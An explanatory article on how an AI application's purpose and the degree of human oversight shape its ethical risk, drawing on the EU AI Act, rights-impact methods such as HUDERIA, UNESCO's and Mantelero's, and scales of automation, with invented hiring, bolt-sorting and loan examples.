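# How an AI system's purpose and the degree of human oversight determine its ethical risk

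## What purpose and human oversight have to do with ethical risk

The ethical risk of an AI application is, roughly, the chance that people will suffer harm or unfair treatment because of how others build and use it. That risk depends largely on the application's purpose and the degree of human oversight. Purpose covers what the application's output is for and whom it affects. Human oversight is the ability of people to understand, monitor, correct, override or stop the system while it is in use. Regulators and researchers consider both when they assess AI applications, but they disagree about how the two relate.

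A simple technique shows why purpose and oversight both matter. A model scores every item in a batch and rejects the lowest-scoring tenth. A manufacturer can run it on photographs of bolts, and an employer can run it on job applications. Either can let the rejections take effect at once or have a person review them first. Suppose the model rejects 100 items from a batch of 1,000, 20 of those rejections are mistakes, and the reviewer finds and reverses 15 of the 20. These numbers are invented and deliberately the same for bolts and applicants. In this example, the catch rate, which is the share of a system's wrong outputs that human oversight corrects before they do harm, is 75 per cent for wrong rejections.

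| Setting | Wrong rejections that stand | What each one costs |
|---|---|---|
| Bolts, no check | 20 | The manufacturer scraps a sound bolt worth a few cents |
| Bolts, human check | 5 | The same |
| Applicants, no check | 20 | A suitable person loses a chance at a job, probably without learning why |
| Applicants, human check | 5 | The same |

The model and its error rate are the same in every case. Using the model on applicants instead of bolts changes the kind of loss and who bears it, while adding a check changes the number of losses. Turning away five suitable people is still worse than scrapping twenty bolts, so hiring remains the riskier use even with a fairly good check. The check may not be worth having on the bolt line, since an inspector's time probably costs more than the fifteen bolts it saves.

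The table leaves out the opposite error, which is accepting a bad item. An interviewer can still turn down an unsuitable applicant whom the system accepts. A cracked bolt that it accepts might only be a nuisance in a garden chair, but in a brake it could kill someone. "Sorts bolts" is therefore too vague a description of the system's purpose, because the risk depends on where the bolts are used. The risk also depends on which pile a human checks. Checking the rejects protects applicants, but it won't catch cracked brake bolts that the system has accepted.

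### Risk and ethical risk

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The four settings fit this definition well because the move from bolts to applicants raises the severity, and the check lowers the probability. However, the definition does not cover who imposes the harm or whether they owed the other person something better.

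Ethical risk has no agreed meaning. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), researchers at Australia's national science agency, reviewed earlier definitions in *Ethical Risk for AI*. IEEE 7000, an engineering standard, defines it as a risk to ethical values. BS 8611, a British standard for robots, defines it as the probability of ethical harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to a hazard. Douglas and colleagues object that the British definition concentrates on harm, although harms and wrongs can each occur without the other. Someone who drives recklessly but hits nobody has arguably wronged other people without harming them.

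Suppose a hiring model marks down every applicant over fifty. It rejects one who also lacks a licence the job requires and would have failed anyway. She has lost nothing, but the employer has still wronged her, and an assessor who counts only lost jobs will miss her case.

Douglas and colleagues define an ethical risk as the possibility that a stakeholder in an AI system fails in one or more ethical responsibilities towards another stakeholder. Stakeholders are the people and groups who can affect the system or be affected by its use. A person is *at* ethical risk when they depend on someone else's decisions about the system, so that a failure by the decision-maker could harm or wrong them.

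To work out who owes what to whom, they sort stakeholders by three roles: who decides about a risk, who benefits from it, and who is exposed to it. A manufacturer that scraps its own sound bolts holds all three roles. In hiring, the employer decides and benefits from faster screening, while the applicant risks being wrongly rejected. Douglas and colleagues similarly distinguish between using AI advice for oneself and using it for someone else. A person who uses a system to pick a film bears the consequences of a bad pick, but when a professional uses one to make decisions for a client, the client bears most of the consequences.

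Dependence of this sort can turn into domination, which in the political theory they draw on means arbitrary power over others, unconstrained by effective and commonly known rules. Their example is a robotaxi trial. Passengers chose to ride and the company answers to them, but pedestrians and other drivers had no choice about the trial and cannot keep the cars off their streets short of campaigning for a ban. Job applicants seem more like the pedestrians, because they chose to apply for the job but did not choose the screening. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret the AI Act, give compatible reasons for strictness about recruitment. It is the main way into the labour market, and employers have more power and information than candidates.

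Douglas and colleagues assume that only humans have moral agency, so responsibility for a rejection stays with people however much of the work the model does. A human reviewer who can reverse a rejection, and must explain it, limits the employer's power over the applicant. But the reviewer is also another stakeholder who can fail. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) repeats a warning from medicine about a "moral crumple zone", in which the people near an opaque system take the blame for its failures. An employer could shift blame onto a reviewer in the same way.

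The responsibility account is also incomplete, because it doesn't measure how serious a failure is. An employer who forgets to acknowledge an application and one who screens out every disabled applicant have both failed in a responsibility. An assessor needs severity and probability to distinguish the two cases, so the two definitions work best together.

### Purpose, provider and deployer

Under the AI Act, a system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. The *provider* is the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. When an employer buys a screening tool, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer, but an employer that builds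 a tool for its own use is both.

Because sales material counts, ranking people is part of a tool's intended purpose if the vendor's brochure promises the five best candidates, even if the manual says only that the tool "organises applications". Use can also change after the sale. Recruiters may start treating a search tool's match count as a ranking, which the vendor never documented but could have predicted. The Act's term for a predictable departure from the intended purpose is *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. An assessor therefore has to read the provider's documents and also find out how the deployer's staff use the tool.

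Above all, the assessor needs to learn whether the application makes or contributes to a *decision about people*, meaning one that evaluates, selects or ranks an identifiable person, or allocates something to them. Screening job applicants involves such a decision. An application that sorts bolts normally doesn't, but it would if someone used its reject rate to grade the machine operators.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

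"Human oversight" covers several different arrangements. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by a European Commission expert group, name three, and most later writing uses the same names.

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. In Kandikatla and Radeljić's example from clinical trials, a system screens possible participants against the eligibility criteria, and a researcher reviews its selections in light of each patient's health, history and other medication.

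With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. In the same setting, a system processes reports of non-serious side effects on its own and flags the cases it cannot handle, such as those with inconsistent coding or a possibly serious side effect, for a person to resolve. This is probably the only practical arrangement on a fast bolt line, where an operator watches the reject rate and stops the line when it jumps.

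With a *human in command*, people decide whether, when and for what purpose the system is used. A hospital's managers are in command if they allow an AI system in one trial, keep it out of another and can withdraw it, even if they never see an individual output.

Researchers use these terms loosely. To illustrate command, Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's predictions of safety risks in a trial, but by the definitions above that researcher is in the loop. The confusion matters because a company can truthfully report that humans are "in command" of its hiring software even if nobody reviews its rejections. The arrangements can also coexist. An employer may be in command of a screening tool and have an analyst on the loop watching monthly statistics, but have no one in the loop when the tool rejects an applicant.

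### Purpose is not the same as sector

An AI system's sector gives some indication of its ethical risk, but the specific use matters too. Kandikatla and Radeljić identify characteristic dangers in healthcare, finance, manufacturing, education and transport. The AI Act's list of sensitive uses starts with eight broad areas, including employment, but covers only specific uses within them. The examples in the Commission's draft guidelines show that two systems in the same building can carry very different risks.

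In a personnel department, a tool that converts the file formats of job applications, or sorts degrees into standard categories without weighing them, does only preparatory work. Software that books interviews or sends acknowledgement emails also plays no part in deciding who gets hired. The guidelines do not classify any of these tools as *high-risk*, the AI Act's term for systems that are permitted but must meet strict requirements because of their intended purpose. A tool that ranks the same applications is high-risk, even if recruiters can override the ranking.

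The guidelines describe a manufacturing company whose system compiles attendance records entered by employees into monthly reports for managers. It doesn't score or flag anyone, so it too is exempt. A scheduling system in a retail or logistics company is not exempt if it ranks workers by punctuality, no-shows and how often they decline shifts, then gives the best shifts to those at the top. Lower-ranked workers may get fewer hours and less pay. A factory that used the same scheduler would also be running a system that evaluates people, whatever the factory made.

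The European Commission's guidelines discuss two tools that write job descriptions. One turns a recruiter's list of tasks and required qualifications into prose, while the other comes up with the required qualifications itself. The guidelines exempt the first and classify the second as high-risk, because setting the requirements is already a step in choosing among applicants. Since the tools share a sector and a technique, an assessor has to distinguish them by how their output affects an applicant's chances.

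### Does oversight lower the risk, or does the risk demand oversight?

The frameworks differ on how purpose and human oversight are related, specifically on whether oversight lowers an application's risk or is a duty that the risk creates.

Many authors treat human oversight as a duty. In a checklist on automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low. Kandikatla and Radeljić assess the risk first and then choose the form of oversight, with a human on the loop for low risk and in the loop for medium or high risk. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) lists oversight among the requirements for AI systems in general and uses the risk class to determine how rigorously a developer must meet it. EU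 law also treats oversight as a duty, since it classifies systems by purpose and then requires oversight.

In the invented example above, however, the number of wrongly rejected applicants fell from twenty to five, which looks like a lower risk. The duty of human oversight would make little sense if it did not reduce risk, since its stated aim in the AI Act is to prevent or minimise risks. Nearly everyone expects oversight to reduce harm, but they disagree about whether an assessor may give credit for that reduction in the rating.

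If a system gets a lower risk rating because humans oversee it, the rating can become a reason to remove that oversight. Suppose a company rates its hiring tool as low-risk because a recruiter reviews every rejection. Low-risk tools do not need a reviewer, so the company removes the recruiter to save the salary, and the rating now describes an arrangement that no longer exists. But if ratings ignore oversight, two employers with the same tool get the same rating even if one has a reviewer who catches most errors and the other has no reviewer. People exposed to the worse arrangement cannot tell from the rating that they are worse off.

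Any credit for human review also depends on whether the review works. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote the scholar Ben Green's 2022 conclusion that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions", and there is experimental evidence that reviewers miss many of a machine's errors. If the reviewer in the example had approved every decision the system made, the catch rate would have been zero and all twenty applicants would have stayed rejected.

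An assessor can keep these issues apart by working in a fixed order:

1. Grade what the application can do to people if its output is wrong or unfair, with no credit yet for oversight.
2. Establish how much of each decision a human makes.
3. Test whether the oversight works, by measuring the catch rate where possible.
4. Turn the findings into a rating, and record how much of it rests on the oversight.

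## Judging what an application can do to the people it affects

An assessor starts by supposing that the application's output is wrong and that nobody stops it from taking effect. What then happens to people determines the first grade. Six questions cover most cases:

1. What does the output decide, or help to decide?
2. Who is subject to the decision?
3. What does a wrong output cost them?
4. How many people does it affect?
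5. Can anyone reverse the harm?
6. Can the person go elsewhere or contest the outcome?

The table gives the answers for a bank's model that refuses loans and a streaming service's model that recommends films. The loan applicant wants to replace the van she works from. All the figures are invented.

| Question | Loan refusal | Film recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether someone may borrow €10,000 | Which film appears first on the screen |
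| Who is subject to it | The applicant | The viewer |
| Cost of a wrong output | Dearer credit, or no van and less work | Ten minutes before she switches the film off |
| People affected | 1,000 wrong refusals a year | 10 million viewers, with one bad pick a week each |
| Reversible | Partly, since a later loan won't bring back lost work | There is almost nothing to reverse |
| Going elsewhere or contesting | Possible if other lenders judge her differently or the bank hears appeals | She picks another film |

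The assessor needs to describe the decision narrowly. "Refuses everyone who scores below 600" describes a decision that can go wrong in a particular way, whereas "credit risk" only names a field of work. The same bank may also approve people who cannot repay, leaving them with debts and a default on their record. This is a different error that causes a different harm, so the assessor has to go through the questions again for it.

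To judge the harm of mistakenly refusing an applicant a loan, the assessor has to consider what happens to her afterwards. If another lender offers her €10,000 at 15 per cent interest instead of 7, and she repays it in one sum after a year, the mistake costs her €800. If nobody else will lend, she may lose the van and the work that depends on it. Someone who wanted a second car would lose much less from the same refusal. An average over all applicants would hide these differences, so it makes more sense to grade the worst realistic outcome for the people who apply.

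The assessor should grade the harm to one person before counting people, because adding up hours lost can make many trivial losses look worse than a few serious ones. The film service affects far more people than the bank, and its 520 million bad picks a year waste about 87 million hours. The bank's total would be only about 2 million hours even if each of the 1,000 wrongly refused borrowers lost a full year's work. But dull films don't take away anyone's livelihood, and each viewer loses less than nine hours over the year, in pieces too small to matter.

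An assessment of harm has to cover everything the system does to the person over time. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the probability of harm depends on whether an assessor considers a single interaction or a year of them. The paper gives the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly. If a viewer saw twenty film recommendations a day, and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of harming them, the chance of at least one harm in a year would be about 52 per cent. A film service that kept offering a depressed teenager films about suicide would need a much higher grade than the one in the table.

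Wrong loan refusals are hard to count because a bank finds out when a borrower defaults but rarely learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a company can treat harms it has never observed as having zero probability, which gives it a reason to collect little data. They use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation of risk suits the company.

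An assessor grading reversibility and appeals can easily give credit for oversight by accident. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), a framework for evaluating models, grades remediability by whether human review or institutional oversight can later mitigate the harm, as when editors correct a news story. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, publishes harm tables in which a system with adequate safeguards gets the lowest score for physical injury. Those scores may suit a final rating, but in a first grade they hide what happens when the review or safeguard fails. The assessor should ask what it would take to restore the applicant's position after a refusal has taken effect. The lack of any appeal should raise the grade, but an appeal procedure on paper shouldn't lower it until there is evidence that refused applicants use it and sometimes win.

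### Why frameworks single out decisions about people

The loan refusal is a decision about people in the sense defined earlier, because it determines whether an identifiable person gets credit. Such decisions can discriminate without anyone intending it. For example, a model trained on past loans may mark down applicants from certain districts, and therefore an ethnic minority that lives there. SCSP lists credit discrimination, where people cannot borrow for reasons unrelated to economic merit, separately from ordinary financial loss. An assessor who considered only the €800 would treat a discriminatory refusal and a typing error as equally bad.

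The bank also has more power than the applicant. It chooses the model, holds the data and sets the cut-off, while she can only decide whether to apply. Her position is close to what Douglas and colleagues call domination, and a right to reasons and an appeal is one way to limit it. She can send in her payslips if the bank tells her that it recorded her income as €1,400 a month instead of €4,100, but she has nothing specific to dispute if it tells her only that her score was too low. SCSP calls this a loss of effective remedy. Gasiola and colleagues count non-discrimination, effective remedy and good administration among the fundamental rights that the AI Act protects from harm.

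Software also repeats its errors on many people. A prejudiced loan officer harms the customers she serves, but a biased model treats similar applicants the same way at every branch. Applying elsewhere may not help, even in a town with many banks, if the lenders share a model. If three lenders each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in ten and their errors are independent, all three will refuse one creditworthy applicant in 1,000. That rises to one in ten if they use the same model, data and cut-off.

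### A machine can kill without deciding about anyone

An autonomous forklift that mistakes a crouching worker for a pallet can kill him without evaluating, selecting or ranking anyone. A film recommendation service chooses films for a particular viewer based on what she has watched, so it arguably makes a decision about a person every time she opens the app. Grading applications by whether they deal with people or things would therefore rank the film service as riskier than the forklift. EU legislators avoided this result by giving products covered by EU safety law their own route to high-risk status, alongside the list of sensitive uses.

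People who want to keep the distinction can reply that physical harms and rights harms need separate scales. Injuries are fairly easy to rank, from a bruise to a death. Rights harms are harder to rank. Gasiola and colleagues explain that a loss of privacy may leave no visible evidence, can matter more to one person than to another, and can have effects that spread too far to trace. Rights harms also lack a common unit. Courts sometimes award money for them, as when an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Yet the Commission concluded in its own impact assessment for the AI Act that nobody could quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

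MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which researchers use to grade reported AI incidents, has a separate scale for each of its 13 categories, including physical harm, financial loss and human rights. Each scale has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and one incident can receive grades in several categories. The taxonomy covers only single incidents, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as a recommendation system's gradual effect on a viewer.

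The reply is sound, but it changes the distinction's purpose. Whether an application makes decisions about people now determines which scales an assessor fills in, and no longer determines how high the grade should be. Some applications need both scales. If the forklift's sensors detect people in wheelchairs less reliably than people on foot, the forklift puts wheelchair users in more physical danger and treats them unequally, even though it makes no decision about them.

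Separate scales cannot show whether a critical injury is worse than a critical loss of privacy. Assessors rarely need to know this, because they can usually let the more severe grade determine how closely to examine the application.

### How published methods grade harm

Three recent methods draw on the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and use nearly the same factors, but combine them differently.

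The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers voluntary guidance to public bodies and companies. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. HUDERIA has four variables:

- **Scale** is how serious the harm is.
- **Scope** is how many people it affects and for how long.
- **Reversibility** is how far those people can return to their earlier position.
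- **Probability** is how likely the harm is.

Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity. Assessors consider each variable for each affected group, since one group may recover easily from a harm that another finds hard to overcome. They also look at a group's *exposure*, the proportion of its members whom the system harms, because an overall rate can hide harm concentrated in one group. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 1,000 of its 50,000 applicants a year, including 300 of the 600 who are recent immigrants. The overall rate is 2 per cent, but the rate is 50 per cent for recent immigrants and 1.4 per cent for everyone else.

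The Council of Europe also tells assessors to consider whether similar systems could together cause wider harm, which would cover the three lenders with one model. Assessors may calculate a score, draw up a matrix or write rules, and the Council suggests that their method should allow for grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many. This freedom makes HUDERIA easy to adapt, but two assessors can both follow it faithfully and grade the same system differently.

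UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, wrote its *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) mainly for officials who buy AI systems. The assessment is more definite and sorts harm into four levels of gravity. *Catastrophic* harm includes death, irreversible injury and loss of liberty. *Critical* harm is a significant and enduring degradation of people's dignity, autonomy, or physical, psychological or moral integrity. *Serious* harm is a temporary degradation of the same things, and *moderate or minor* harm falls short of that. Assessors then list the affected parties and how long the effects will last, and use four-level scales to rate how likely the harm is and how far it can be remedied.

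The film recommendation ranks at the bottom of this scale. Its gravity is minor, and its remediability is high because UNESCO counts annoyances and irritations among the harms people overcome without any problem. The loan refusal is harder to place. Its gravity is probably serious, or critical if the applicant loses her work for good. Its remediability is medium if she only pays extra costs, but low if she suffers an economic loss with lasting effects.

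UNESCO's gravity levels have two weaknesses. First, they depend heavily on how long a harm lasts. Remediability measures much the same thing, so a permanent harm counts twice, while a brief but terrible one may be rated too low. Second, the single scale treats a broken arm and a temporary loss of dignity as equally grave because both are temporary degradations. Separate scales would avoid that comparison. UNESCO concedes that severity is relative and depends partly on the arbitrary judgement of project teams.

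The third method, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), is for researchers who apply for EU funding. The European Commission's research department published it in May 2026. Mantelero, a legal scholar, wrote it with the help of Commission staff, and it carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that researchers grade each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. They weigh the likelihood and gravity of the harm, the number of people exposed to it and the effort needed to remedy it. They do not produce a numerical score or average across rights.

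*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) bases likelihood on the probability of harm and the number of people exposed, and severity on the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to reverse it. The number of people therefore counts toward likelihood, whereas the Council of Europe and UNESCO count it toward severity. If a system could wrongly cut off the income of five people, the small number could lower the severity rating under the Council of Europe's HUDERIA unless the assessor guards against it. In Mantelero's method, severity stays high because it concerns what happens to each person. This fits better with grading the harm to one person first.

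From 2 December 2027, the law will require certain deployers of high-risk systems to complete an assessment of this kind before they start using them, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (November 2026). The draft template is separate from Mantelero's method and is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

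### What multiplying and averaging can hide

With several grades in hand, an assessor may want to reduce them to one number. A common way to combine probability and severity is *expected risk*, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

One way to score an application's risk is to multiply the probability of each possible harm by its severity and add up the results. A harm with a severity of 1,000,000 and a probability of one in a million then adds 1 to the total, the same as a harm with a severity of 2 and a probability of one in two. If 1 counts as minimal, a remote disaster is rated as minimal along with a common nuisance. Gasiola and colleagues object to this result and argue that the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which an assessor grades severity, sets a threshold and estimates probability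 only for harms above it. They note that the Act bans some practices because of how badly those practices interfere with people's rights, however rarely the harm occurs.

Assessors who grade by severity first need to limit themselves to outcomes that are realistic for the people affected. Almost any application, even a film recommender, could kill someone through a sufficiently odd chain of events. If assessors counted such cases, they would grade every application as catastrophic, and the grades would be useless. Once they have identified the realistic severe outcomes, they need to use probability to decide which ones need attention first.

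Averaging across rights causes a different problem. Mantelero argues in the 2024 article that a small effect on one right cannot compensate for a large effect on another. His example is a credit-scoring system that discriminates, which remains discriminatory however well it protects other rights. He criticises the combined scores in a Canadian government tool and in an early proposal for HUDERIA on these grounds. Invented grades for two systems show what can happen:

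| Right | Credit scoring | Shop chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Very high (4) | Medium (2) |
| Data protection | Low (1) | Medium (2) |
| Freedom of expression | Low (1) | Medium (2) |
| Health | Low (1) | Medium (2) |
| **Average** | **1.75** | **2** |
| **Highest grade** | **4** | **2** |

Averaging the grades ranks the chatbot as riskier and gives the bank's system a score below medium, despite the severe discrimination. The bank could lower its score further by including rights that its system barely affects. Four more "low" grades would reduce the average to about 1.4 without changing anything for the applicants.

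The arithmetic is also arbitrary. "Low" to "very high" is an *ordinal* scale, which ranks harms without measuring the distance between them, so the four levels could just as reasonably stand for 1, 3, 9 and 27 as for 1, 2, 3 and 4. That change would give credit scoring an average of 7.5 and the chatbot 3, reversing their order.

Numerical scores are less of a problem when they are compared only within a single right. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) gives each right a numerical score based on severity and probability, and applies the method to a use case called LoanLens. A bank could use such scores to check whether a change to its model had reduced discrimination. The scores would still be ordinal judgements, so a fall from 8 to 4 would not mean the bank had halved the harm.

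Taking the highest grade is safer than averaging, but it loses information, because a system with one "very high" grade gets the same result as a system with five. One overcautious assessor can also give a harmless system the top result. An assessor should therefore report every grade with a sentence explaining it, and use the highest to decide how closely to examine the system.

### Common errors

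Assessors often grade an application by its sector because that is easiest to find out, even though two tools in one personnel department can carry very different risks. UNESCO has assessors record the business function, such as human resources or logistics, separately from the sector, and the function is usually more informative. Even a precise label can mislead if it settles the grade in advance. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) criticizes the AI Act's classification by intended use for this reason, and proposes that assessors work through scenarios in which several risk factors interact. For a tool that predicts reoffending, they would weigh the conditions that make harm more likely against the measures that make it less likely. Assessors using this method for a first grade should leave out human review and consider it later.

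The model's sophistication is no better a guide. A bank can refuse everyone from certain postcodes with one line of code, and a film service may use a huge neural network just to choose a comedy. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) warns that even less complex systems can contain biases and lead to discrimination, so it wants regulators to interpret the legal definition of AI broadly. A complex model can be harder to explain, but the assessor should record that as an obstacle to contesting the decision, not as a harm in itself.

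The mistake of counting only harm to the user is harder to notice, because the word "user" is ambiguous. SCSP's tables describe a person who cannot get a job because of discrimination as "the end-user", although the end user of hiring software is normally a recruiter. UNESCO's form has a question about whether users can opt out of an output, challenge it or reverse it. A bank could truthfully tick all three because its loan officers can override the model, even though loan applicants can do none of them. The assessor should answer separately for the staff who operate a system and the people subject to it.

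Other people may depend on them. UNESCO has one category for secondary parties, such as a patient's family, and another for people nobody expected the system to affect. If the applicant cannot replace her van, her assistant may lose his job as well. In the warehouse, the forklift's user may be a manager in an upstairs office, while a visiting delivery driver walks across the floor where it operates.

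## Establishing how much of the decision a human makes

An assessor grades harm on the assumption that nobody intervenes, then has to find out who could intervene and what resources they would have. Companies tend to answer in one sentence, such as "a loan officer makes the final decision", which can describe very different arrangements. One officer may read the whole file and form a view before opening the model's score, while another may approve the day's refusals in a batch.

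A description that an outsider can check answers seven questions:

1. Which parts of the work does the system do?
2. Who reviews its output, and what do they know about the subject?
3. Does the review come before or after the decision takes effect?
4. Do they review every case, only refusals, a sample, or only complaints?
5. What do they see besides the output, and in what order?
6. How much time do they have for each case?
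7. What can they change, and whose permission do they need?

Suppose a bank's model refuses 40 loan applications each working day, and a loan officer has two hours a day to review every refusal before it goes out. That gives her an average of three minutes per case, but reading an applicant's payslips and bank statements takes fifteen. She can read at most eight files a day properly, and only if she spends no time on the other 32. The bank can truthfully report that a person approves every refusal, even though a person could have decided at most a fifth of them.

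This calculation gives only an upper limit, since the officer may read fewer files or follow the score even after reading them. It is an easy first step, though, because it doesn't require access to the model. The figures should come from work schedules, system logs and the reviewers themselves, because a written procedure shows what managers intended, which may differ from what reviewers do.

### Scales of automation and autonomy

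Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who studied how people work with machines, gave the standard answer to the question of what the system does in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For the choice itself, the three researchers used a ten-level scale:

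| Level | The computer's part in the choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | It lists all the options |
| 3 | It cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | It recommends one |
| 5 | It carries out its recommendation once a person approves |
| 6 | It gives a person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | It acts, then always reports to a person |
| 8 | It acts, and reports if someone asks |
| 9 | It acts, and reports only if its program calls for a report |
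| 10 | It acts alone and disregards people |

Up to level 5 there is a human in the loop. At levels 6 and 7 there can be a human on the loop, as long as somebody is watching. The bank's system comes out like this:

| Stage | What happens at the bank | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The system collects the form, the account history and a credit agency's score | High |
| Analysing | The model turns them into a score of its own | High |
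| Choosing | The system proposes to refuse anyone below 600, and the officer approves or reverses | Level 5 |
| Acting | The system sends the letter | High |

If the bank's system sent refusals at six o'clock unless the officer objected, the decision would move to level 6. An applicant could then be refused a loan because the officer was off sick.

Separating the stages also shows which errors a reviewer can catch. For example, an officer who sees only the final score cannot spot an income that was recorded wrongly at the gathering stage, even with full power to reverse the refusal. Parasuraman and his co-authors were willing to automate gathering and analysis heavily in air traffic control, provided the systems were reliable. For risky situations, they advised that the computer should only suggest a course of action.

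Their scale describes the operator's position, which can differ from that of the person affected. If software narrows 200 applications to a shortlist of ten and a recruiter hires from it, the recruiter is at level 3. But the software has already rejected the other 190 applicants, possibly without anyone ever reviewing that decision. It therefore makes sense to classify the arrangement separately for each outcome a person can receive. The scale also leaves out time and information, so an officer with three minutes and one with fifteen are both at level 5.

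How much of the decision a human makes is harder to establish for AI agents, because an agent plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, and one request can lead to dozens of choices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. The hiring examples in the table are invented.

| Level | User's role | An agent that helps to fill a vacancy |
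|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The recruiter runs the process and gives the agent single tasks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the planning and the work, and the recruiter can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the recruiter for preferences and expert advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but asks for approval at certain points |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, while the recruiter can read the log and switch it off |

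Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A company can run a very capable agent at level 1. It can also end up with a level nobody chose. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a commentary for recruiters, that OpenAI turned on its Dots agents by default for enterprise customers at the start of December 2026.

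At level 4, how much the human decides depends almost entirely on which steps require approval. If the agent requests approval before making an offer but not before discarding an application, the recruiter approves one decision and the agent makes the other 199 by itself. An assessor can use the agent scale to describe the overall arrangement, but still has to apply the four stages to each kind of decision about people.

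### A template for the whole arrangement

Neither scale covers who the reviewers are or what their employer rewards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template that covers both. Twenty researchers developed it from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. They define human oversight as deliberate, meaning that an organisation has given someone the role and trained them for it, which excludes a colleague who happens to notice a mistake.

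The template begins with the *task layer*, which covers the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. The *oversight layer* has matching entries for the oversight task, any monitoring technology, the overseers and their organisation. One person can have a role in both layers, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also corrects it. The last part describes how overseers repeatedly monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene.

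Gaube and colleagues recommend filling in the oversight parts up to three times, once for each type of oversight. *Real-time* oversight addresses individual outputs before they do harm. *Systemic* oversight identifies patterns over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign. *Compliance* oversight enforces laws and contracts.

One worked example is a system that scores recorded job interviews. It transcribes each applicant's answers and gives a suitability score from 0 to 100 per cent, using a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview, but may ignore them. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores.

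| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Hiring manager | Technician | Compliance officers |
| Monitors | Transcription errors, audio quality and accents for each applicant | Benchmarks over time, including shifts in scores between groups | Problems that the others report |
| Has to judge | Whether the score is fit to use for this applicant | Whether the system works properly for groups | Whether a problem is a fairness problem |
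| Can intervene by | Ignoring the score and assessing the applicant independently | Warning the others or stopping the scoring | Warning the others, stopping the scoring or proposing a fix |

In the hiring case, filling in the form revealed that two people formally had oversight duties and each might have left the work to the other. A company that writes only "humans oversee the system" would probably miss this weakness.

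The completed example has other gaps that an assessor should pursue. It lists the large number of applicants and the limited time for review as a risk, but gives no figure for either. Overseers intervene at their own discretion, with no set standard for how bad a transcript must be before the manager disregards the score. The manager's warning tool tracks audio and transcription, so it does not warn the manager when the system transcribes an applicant perfectly but still underrates them.

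The manager's incentives also matter. Gaube and colleagues list willingness as a condition for a successful intervention, along with authority, skill and an understanding of the situation. In their example, the manager is responsible for completing the hiring quickly. Ignoring a score means assessing the applicant from scratch, so a manager under time pressure has a reason to rely on it.

### When a score is already the decision

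How much of a decision a human makes determines which rights the affected person has. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows exceptions when a contract requires the decision, legislation authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

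Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations an incentive to add a human signature. EU data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The loan officer with three minutes per case would struggle to consider all that data.

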